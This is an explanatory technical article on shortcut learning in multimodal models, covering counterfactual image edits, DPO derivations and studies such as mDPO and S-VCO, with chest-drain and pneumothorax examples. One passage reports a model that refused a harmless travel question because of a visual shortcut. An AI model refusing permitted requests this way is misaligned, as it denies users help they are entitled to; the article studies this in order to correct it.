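# Preference optimisation with counterfactual examples against spurious correlations in multimodal models

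## What are spurious correlations, counterfactual examples and preference optimisation?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images (sometimes video or audio) as well as text, and answers in text. Such models often get the right answer from a feature that merely tends to accompany it in the training data, which is called a spurious correlation, and they go wrong when the feature appears without that answer. One proposed remedy combines counterfactual examples with preference optimisation. Counterfactual examples are copies of a training item with one chosen feature changed, and preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of items where one counts as better. In well-built pairs, the misleading feature no longer points to the better item, so the model has to use something else.

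### From an image and a question to an answer

To answer "Is there a pneumothorax?" from a chest X-ray, a multimodal model can use an image encoder, a neural network for pictures, to turn the X-ray into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the image. A language model processes these vectors together with the question and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could start the answer. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with this structure. The model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that joins an image encoder to a language model.

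Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, or in logarithms

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the input (image and question together), $y$ the answer, $y_{<t}$ the part of it already written, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The training methods below all work by pushing this number up for some answers and, in some cases, down for others.

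The wording of a model's answer is poor evidence that the model used the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) quotes four open models' answers about whether one X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which it does. Two answered yes and described the edge of the collapsed lung. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B answered no in equally confident radiological language, and neither answered yes for any of the 432 pneumothorax-positive X-rays in the test.

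Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to adapt a model to a task. Developers collect inputs together with the answers they want, written $y^*$, and training raises the probability of each such answer token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Myronenko and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 hospital reports that another language model had rewritten in the style of a radiologist thinking aloud, plus about 500,000 follow-up questions and answers. One example report concerns a patient with a small right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube. The rewritten version first mentions the tube, which it says suggests an earlier procedure, and mentions the pneumothorax two paragraphs later. SFT raises the probability of the word "pneumothorax" at that point. The loss is the same whether the model predicted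 the word from the air around the lung in the image, from the tube in the image, or from the words "chest tube" a few lines earlier.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and the chest drain

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule the model has learned that relies on such a link. So the correlation belongs to the data and the shortcut to the model, and a dataset can contain a correlation that no model trained on it has picked up. (Usage is loose here. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, use "shortcut" for the correlation itself, and they complain that "artifact", "bias" and "hidden stratification" circulate as names for much the same thing.)

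Some shortcuts rely only on the text. One is the language prior, a model's tendency to give the answer that the text alone makes likely, whatever the image shows. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes text-only shortcuts of this sort, which succeed on data like the training data but fail on other data.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without giving it the images. It got 55.3% right, only a little above the 52.0% that always answering "no" would score, but it beat two of the five multimodal models in the comparison. Its 91.8% score on the 452 questions from a set in which every finding was present is weak evidence of expertise, because it said yes to 92.6% of all the questions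 about whether a finding was present. LLaVA-Med-7B, which did receive the images, said yes to every question it answered.

Shortcuts in the image itself are harder to spot. The running example here is the chest drain, a well-studied case. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Hospitals continue to take X-rays after the drain is in, so their archives hold many images that show both the disease and its treatment. Because the drain is easy to see and the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be faint, a model trained on such an archive to predict "pneumothorax" may well learn to find the drain.

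*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in an image classifier with no language component, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraxes it had missed were ones without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraxes with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A hospital choosing software would see the overall figure, although the classifier performs worse on patients who have not yet been treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

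Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with a classifier trained on CheXpert, a different collection. They used the same number of negative X-rays in each test and varied only the pneumothorax cases. The AUC was 0.85 when all of those cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had used, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. These results show that the classifier detects pneumothorax more easily when a drain is present. They don't show how often a drain alone would cause a false alarm, because the tests included no X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax.

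*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) deliberately builds a correlation between drains and pneumothorax into its training data. A drain appears in 75% of the training X-rays with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without one, while the test set has equal numbers of all four combinations. Predicting a pneumothorax whenever there is a drain, without looking at the lungs, would be right 75% of the time on the training data but only 50% of the time on the test set, which is no better than chance.

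The evidence is patchier for models that combine images with text. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text and do not write anything. According to the abstract, all six did worse on images without drains. The results section excludes CXR-CLIP from this finding; on a separate general test, that model had detected pneumothorax no better than chance. The other five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

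*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. Simple classifiers trained on the image encoder of MedCLIP, one of those six models, got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The shortcut may be weak in that set-up, or poor labels may be hiding it. Of five X-rays that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one. The frequency of drains is also somewhat uncertain. In their data, non-experts labelled 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images (63%) as showing a drain, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had counted 80%.

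The closest example to the drain shortcut in a large multimodal model involves pacemaker wires and ECG leads. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports on a model asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", and the images that activated this concept showed these devices. They are signs that a doctor already suspected something, but the disease itself is elsewhere in the image.

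### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Comparing X-rays with and without drains is a weak test because the patients also differ. Someone with a drain may have had a larger collapse to begin with, or may be sicker in other ways that show on the image. A cleaner test would use the same patient's X-ray and change only whether it shows a drain.

That is the job of a counterfactual example: a copy of an input, an answer or a reasoning step that differs from the original in one chosen feature and keeps the rest as far as possible. Suppose an editor erases the drain and leaves the collapsed lung alone. The right answer is still yes, and a model that switches to no was relying on the drain. Now suppose the editor keeps the drain and repaints the lung as fully expanded. The right answer becomes no, and a model that goes on saying yes has failed in the opposite direction. (Crossing the two edits gives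 four versions of one X-ray.)

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding surgeons' pen marks to photographs of skin lesions could flip a classifier's output. *RoentMod* (2025) applies this kind of image editing to chest X-rays, using a model to modify them in order to find and correct shortcuts.

Swapping the entire image is a cruder intervention. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the right answer was the opposite. The three multimodal models that did respond to the image still kept about half of their previously correct answers, even though those answers were now wrong. A swap like this can show whether an answer depends on the image, but not which part it depends on, because everything changes at once. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues used something closer to a minimal edit. They blacked out the region that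 a radiologist had marked and compared the result with blacking out a region of equal size elsewhere.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, uses "counterfactual" in a stricter sense, to mean what would have happened in the same case under an intervention. Working this out requires a causal model and takes three steps. First, one infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what actually happened. Next, one sets the variable of interest to a new value, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Finally, one runs the model forward with the hidden circumstances held fixed.

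The two meanings of "counterfactual" can call for different images. In Pearl's sense, one might ask what this patient's X-ray would have shown if nobody had put in a drain. The answer is probably a lung in worse shape, since the air would have had no way out. The minimal edit shows the same lung without the drain, and possibly no untreated version of this patient would ever have produced that image. This difference matters little for catching shortcuts, because the aim is to test how the model uses the image, not how the treatment affected the patient. One can also ask a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense about the model, namely what it would have answered to this X-ray if the drain's pixels had been different. Running the model again on the edited image, with any random choices held fixed, answers that question directly, whereas nobody can go back and leave the same patient untreated.

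### From preferences to a loss

So far, the edited image has served only as a test. Using it for training requires a way to show the model which of two items is better. A preference pair does this by marking one of two items for the same task as chosen and the other as rejected. For an X-ray with a drain and a fully expanded lung, the chosen answer might be "No, the lung reaches the chest wall" and the rejected one "Yes, a chest drain is in place".

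Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. It measures both probabilities against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training. The established method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO starts from the same objective but trains the language model with a single loss and no separate reward model.

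It begins with a model of how people choose, due to Bradley and Terry (1952). Suppose every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that someone prefers the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ is then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 5 to both changes nothing.

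Next comes the aim of training, which is to collect as much reward as possible without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the model's distribution over answers has moved away from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

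$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$\pi^*$ is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. It is the optimum because the objective can be written as $-\beta\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)]$. The term with $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

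As a recipe this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels, because both answers belong to the same input $x$. (If the chosen and the rejected item came with different images there would be two different $Z$ terms, and in general they would not cancel.) What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Replacing the ideal $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the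 loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The derivation does not require $x$ to be text. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the multimodal version, in which $x$ is an image plus a question and is the same for both answers.

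For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, and that partway through training the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about 37% as probable. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.57, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. The table compares this case with three others.

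| State of training | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The worked case | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Wrong way round | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Both answers down | −2 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The last column comes from the gradient, which gives the direction of each training step. Write $\hat r$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the reward that the model implicitly assigns. Then

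$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets this weight, which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The weight shrinks slowly, however. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference probability reaches 0.95 only when the gap between the two log-ratios is about 29, so training keeps pushing the two log-probabilities apart long after the model ranks the pair correctly.

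The chosen answer can become less probable even though the loss pushes it upwards, and Wang and colleagues observed that this often happens in multimodal training. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has fallen to about 14% of its original probability, but the loss is the same 0.55 as in the worked case. One likely reason for the fall is that both answers depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the rejected answer's probability can also lower that of a similar chosen answer. If that is right, counterfactual pairs should be especially prone to this problem, because the people who build them try to make the two answers as alike as possible.

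## Why does ordinary preference training leave shortcuts in place?

In an ordinary preference pair, the chosen and rejected answers share the same image, so the model can't identify the better answer from the image alone. The image helps only if the model compares it with the content of each answer. But the wording always differs between the two answers, and the model can lower the loss without that comparison by learning any difference in wording that tends to go with the better answer.

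In the earlier pair, "No, the lung reaches the chest wall" is preferred to "Yes, a chest drain is in place". The model can lower the loss by learning to find the edge of the lung, but also by saying "no" more often to every question or by mentioning drains less. Each of these changes widens the gap between the two log-ratios.

A small calculation shows how far wording can take a model over a whole dataset. Suppose some feature of the wording points to the chosen answer in a fraction $p$ of the pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. A model that uses nothing else gives a margin $m$ to whichever answer has the feature, and its average loss is

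$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.9$, the best margin is about 2.2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33 although the model has learned nothing about images. At that margin, the update weight on pairs that the wording rule gets right has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, so nine tenths of the data have little effect on further updates. The other tenth, where the rule fails, has a weight of 0.9 per pair. If $p$ is 1, there are no such pairs, and the loss can approach zero on wording alone.

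### Training with the images removed

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open multimodal model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from a dataset called Silkie, then repeating the training with all the images removed. On MMHalBench, a benchmark for claims the image doesn't support, scored from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or even slightly better. It should have done clearly worse if DPO had been teaching the model to compare answers with images. Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference" because the model learns which answer to prefer, but that preference doesn't depend on the image as it should.

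The experiment is striking but small, with one model of 3 billion parameters and one benchmark. Ordinary DPO also raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could have accounted for. Wang and colleagues plot the score of the run without images but don't give the number. Adding more preference pairs didn't help ordinary DPO. The objective that Wang and colleagues propose, which also compares images, raised the score to 2.96, so the model had plenty of room to improve.

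Others have since reached the same conclusion. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2024) attributes the neglect of images to training methods that prioritise text preferences, and *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) still treats the imbalance between image and text as a central challenge.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examined what DPO does when an image and a text give conflicting evidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever came second. Its normalised gap was 69% in favour of the text when the image came first, and 68% in favour of the image when the text came first. DPO on 1,834 pairs made the model follow misleading images less often overall. But it didn't make the model's use of the two more balanced, since the preference for the image shrank only slightly when the text came first, and the preference for the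 text grew stronger when the image came first.

### Reward models that don't need the image

The most detailed evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who studied reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details*. A multimodal reward model takes an image, a question and an answer, and returns a score. They built theirs from InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal model, by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. The training loss has the same form as DPO's, with this number in place of $\beta$ times the log-ratio, so a rule based on wording can lower either loss. But Li and colleagues didn't test DPO itself.

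Li and colleagues used three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. Li and colleagues held back test questions from each dataset and made sure that no image appeared in both training and test data.

Li and colleagues first trained and tested reward models without any images. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, these models picked the chosen answer 85.4% of the time for VLFeedback, 99.5% for POVID and 85.5% for RLHF-V. Models that had the images at both stages scored 87.1%, 100.0% and 87.0%. The text alone therefore predicts the preferences almost as well as the text and images together, but that doesn't prove that a model trained with images relies on the text. To check this, they trained models with images and removed the images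 only for the test. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average.

A text-only rule might still be a good one if it worked everywhere. To find out, they tested each reward model on all three datasets, which gives three tests on similar data and six on different data. These are the accuracies of the standard models, trained and tested with images:

| Training data | Test: VLFeedback | Test: POVID | Test: RLHF-V |
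|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy is 91.4% on data similar to the training data and 68.1% on different data. The model trained on POVID is perfectly accurate on POVID data but no better than chance on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of this gap. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

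The way people build the preference pairs helps explain these results. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID's, so a preference for long answers would help on RLHF-V and hurt on POVID. Length can't be the only shortcut, because text-only models stayed accurate on test sets that Li and colleagues had balanced for length. In POVID, they found that the inserted errors often describe things the question didn't ask about, and a model can learn to score such descriptions lower without checking whether they are true. When they slightly reworded both answers in one example, neither the standard nor the text-only reward model scored the chosen answer higher.

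To link the failures to the text, Li and colleagues divided each out-of-distribution test set into pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and pairs that it ranked wrongly. The standard model's accuracy was, on average, 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model ranked wrongly. I would expect some gap even if neither model used shortcuts, since pairs that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other. But a gap this large fits the other evidence that the two models have learned much the same rule.

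### Giving more weight to the pairs that text can't settle

Their remedy uses the text-only model to decide which training pairs matter most. Training starts with two identical copies of the reward model. One sees the images and the other doesn't, and both learn from the same pairs. For each pair, the software computes the loss of the copy with images, $\mathcal{L}$, and that of the text-only copy, $\mathcal{L}_t$, and combines them into a weight:

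$$\mathrm{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}.$$

The shortcut-failure coefficient (SFC) is a weight that multiplies $\mathcal{L}$ before each update to the copy with images. The weight is held fixed during the update, so the model can't lower its loss by changing it. The developers discard the text-only copy after training, so running the reward model takes no more compute than before.

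Suppose the copy with images gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.8 on each of two pairs, which is a loss of 0.22. On the first pair, the text-only copy gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.95, so its loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight is about 0.19. On the second, the text-only copy gives it only 0.2, so its loss is 1.61 and the weight is about 0.88, which makes the second pair count almost five times as much as the first.

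With this change, average accuracy over the six out-of-distribution tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on data similar to the training data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models gained less on the out-of-distribution tests, with increases of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion.

The reweighted reward models were also better than the standard ones at choosing answers. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question, picked the one with the highest reward, and asked GPT-4o to grade it. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, the model scored 43.4 without any selection. With RLHF-V as the training set, selection by the standard reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. Across three benchmarks and three training sets, the reweighted reward model beat the standard one in all nine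 comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point.

*DA-DPO* (2026) takes a related approach within DPO, giving hard pairs more influence and limiting how much easy ones can change the model. But difficulty is a less direct guide to whether the image matters. Two answers can be hard to rank because both are nearly right, and the image may still determine which answer is better in an easy pair.

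Reweighting can't create pairs the dataset lacks. The text-only model got all but two of POVID's 400 test pairs right (99.5%). If the training data are similar, only about 80 of their roughly 16,000 pairs contradict the wording rule. Reweighting can also use pairs that the text-only model gets right with low confidence, but that still leaves few useful pairs.

### Can DPO make a correlation worse?

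In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim that DPO amplifies shortcuts, which is a stronger claim than that it leaves them in place. They study text-based recommendation, without images. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a list of items a user liked and names another. Each preference pair consists of an item the user liked and one to rank below it.

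Confounders are hidden circumstances that affect both the user's history and the next choice. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together. A model trained on purchases from that time may learn to predict that people who buy one want the other, which stops being useful when the lockdowns end.

The argument for amplification starts by assuming that the model's log-probability is a weighted sum of features. One feature, $f_E$, reflects the confounder and has weight $w_E$. The gradient of the DPO loss for this weight is

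$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial w_E} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(f_E(y_w) - f_E(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin for the pair. At the start, $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. If the feature is stronger in chosen items on average, the gradient is negative and the first training step increases $w_E$. Zhao and colleagues conclude that $w_E$ keeps growing, and they assume a constant gradient to show that it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

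The first part of this is right, but the second is too strong. As training proceeds, $\sigma(-m)$ becomes larger for pairs that the feature gets wrong, and those pairs push the weight back down. In the earlier calculation with $p = 0.9$, growth stops at a margin of 2.2. If a feature never points to the rejected item, no pairs push its weight down in this way. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error under a change of environment. This bound rises with $w_E$, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee more error.

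Their experiments give the claim some support. After DPO, the model recommended popular items more often and obscure ones less often than before. DPO also had a lower hit rate than SFT alone on shifted data, meaning that the item the user chose appeared less often in the model's top ten. The hit rate was 0.43% for DPO against 0.55% for SFT on MovieLens (film ratings), and 0.19% against 0.52% on Book-Crossing (book ratings).

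All of these rates are tiny, and the MovieLens gap is somewhat uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report their own method's hit rate as 0.61% in one table and 0.58% in another. The gap is much larger on Book-Crossing, where a variant of DPO called DMPO nearly matched an SFT-based method on data like the training data (1.61% against 1.64%) but fell far behind on shifted data (0.19% against 0.53%). One would expect this pattern if preference training had strengthened a correlation that no longer held in the shifted data. The results don't identify that correlation, and the two tests involved different shifts, since the MovieLens test changed the time period and the Book-Crossing test changed which books users could have seen.

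Zhao and colleagues' remedy, CausalDPO, groups training examples by the similarity of their internal representations and treats each group as a possible environment. It then adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the model's outputs are distributed differently across the groups. The hit rate on the shifted Book-Crossing data rose to 0.64%. Like the reweighting of reward models, CausalDPO works with the pairs already in the dataset. The rejected items in those pairs were drawn at random from the catalogue. Most items in a large catalogue are obscure, so random drawing probably makes popularity a good clue to which item was chosen.

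### Pairs that the shortcut gets wrong

A more direct remedy is to supply pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong preference. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows what such pairs might look like. A user asks how to get "these items" from the Mexican border into the United States. The model rightly declined to help when the picture showed drugs, but it also failed to give a useful answer when the picture showed a suitcase. In a small test of ten such questions, swapping in harmless images cut the model's pass rate by 50%.

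One could turn this case into two preference pairs with the same question and the same two answers, a refusal and some travel advice. With the drugs, the refusal is the chosen answer; with the suitcase, the advice is. A model that ignores the images must give the refusal the same margin $m$ over the advice both times, so its total loss is

$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m).$$

This loss is smallest at $m = 0$, where each pair has a loss of 0.69, the same as at the start of training. No rule based on the text alone can do better, so the model has to use something in the images to lower the loss.

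A model trained on pairs of images with opposite preferred answers may still rely on a visual shortcut. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and one image shows a collapsed lung with a chest drain while the other shows a healthy lung without one. The preferred answer differs between the images, so the model can't get both right from the text alone, but it can by checking for the drain. To prevent this, the training data must also include a healthy lung with a drain or a collapsed lung without one.

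## How are altered images turned into a training signal?

Developers use altered images in two ways. They can keep the answer fixed and change the image, training the model to make "the lung reaches the chest wall" more probable with the X-ray it describes than with an altered copy, which is called the rejected image. They can also show the model a degraded input only to collect the bad answer it gives, then restore the original input and train the model to prefer a good answer to the bad one.

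### Same answer, different image

After finding that DPO worked about as well without images, Wang and colleagues added two terms to its loss and called the result mDPO. Write $m_w$ for the original image, $m_l$ for the rejected image, $q$ for the question, and $\hat r(m,q,y)$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio of answer $y$ given that image and question. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w)-\hat r(m_w,q,y_l)\big) -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w)-\hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big) -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w)-\delta\big).$$

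The training objective begins with the ordinary DPO loss, which compares two answers. The middle term compares two images paired with the same answer. If training makes that answer more probable by the same amount whatever the image shows, this term doesn't change, so learning a rule based only on wording can't reduce it.

The last term is an anchor, with $\delta = 0$ in the standard setting. It grows as the chosen answer becomes less probable relative to the reference model, a drop that the DPO loss alone doesn't prevent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchor loss is 0.80 when the chosen answer's log-ratio is −2 and 0.60 when it is +2.

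Wang and colleagues trained two open models on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs, using random crops of the original images as the rejected images. The table shows the results on three benchmarks. The middle column is the share of answers that mention an object that isn't in the image, and coverage is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench (0–6) | Answers with an invented object | Coverage (AMBER) |
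|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Removing the image term lowers Bunny's MMHalBench score the most, from 2.96 to 2.36, while removing the anchor lowers it to 2.50. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 0.83 before training to 4.17, compared with 1.50 for DPO. Some of the fall in invented objects may come from saying less, since Bunny's coverage also fell by about 8 points, though LLaVA's did not.

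### Minimal pairs, used in both directions

If the rejected image always looks cropped, the model can learn to make every answer less probable for cropped-looking images without comparing the answer with the image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to cropping and added noise in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*. They instead use rejected images that contradict the answer in a particular detail, such as showing a cat where the answer mentions a dog.

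They first measured an existing model's perplexity on 1,000 captions with the matching image, with a contradicting image and with no image. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. On average, it was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image. The low perplexity without an image might be because captions are predictable from text alone, but a matching image should still give lower perplexity than a contradicting one.

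This matters for how one reads the image term. Suppose training produces a model that ignores images entirely. Its own probabilities for the two images are then equal and cancel, which leaves a margin of

$$\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)\big].$$

A model that ignores the image has a negative margin if the reference model finds the caption more probable with the right image, and a positive margin if the reference model finds it more probable with the wrong one. In the second case, the loss can fall just because the model has stopped reacting to images. The model favours the right image only if its margin is larger than the one it would get by ignoring images.

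Wu and colleagues' loss, S-VCO, uses the no-image case as a midpoint. Leaving out the question, which is always the same, and writing $\varnothing$ for no image, the loss for an answer $y_w$, its image $i_w$ and a contradicting image $i_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VCO}}(i_w,y_w,i_l) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(i_w,y_w)-\hat r(\varnothing,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,y_w)-\hat r(i_l,y_w)\big).$$

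The matching image should make the answer more probable than no image does, and the contradicting image should make it less probable. S-VCO then adds the same loss with the roles swapped, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VCO}}(i_l,y_l,i_w)$, where $y_l$ is the answer that fits $i_l$. With the swap, a model can't reduce the combined loss by making every answer less probable for images that look edited, because that widens one margin and narrows another by the same amount.

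The training pairs came from two existing collections with about 128,000 counterfactual pairs between them. Wu and colleagues kept pairs that SigLIP, an image encoder of the kind multimodal models use, rated as similar and that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, rated as different. GPT-4o turned the captions into questions and answers. The resulting dataset, MVC, has 11,149 pairs. They differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. These are the scores for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, with all three methods trained on MVC:

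| Benchmark | Kind | Before | DPO | mDPO | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | Vision-centred | 67.6 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| MMVP | Vision-centred | 69.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| RealworldQA | Vision-centred | 57.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| MM-Vet | General | 41.0 | 41.5 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| LLaVABench | General | 74.5 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| MMHalBench (0–6) | Hallucination | 2.74 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 3.28 |
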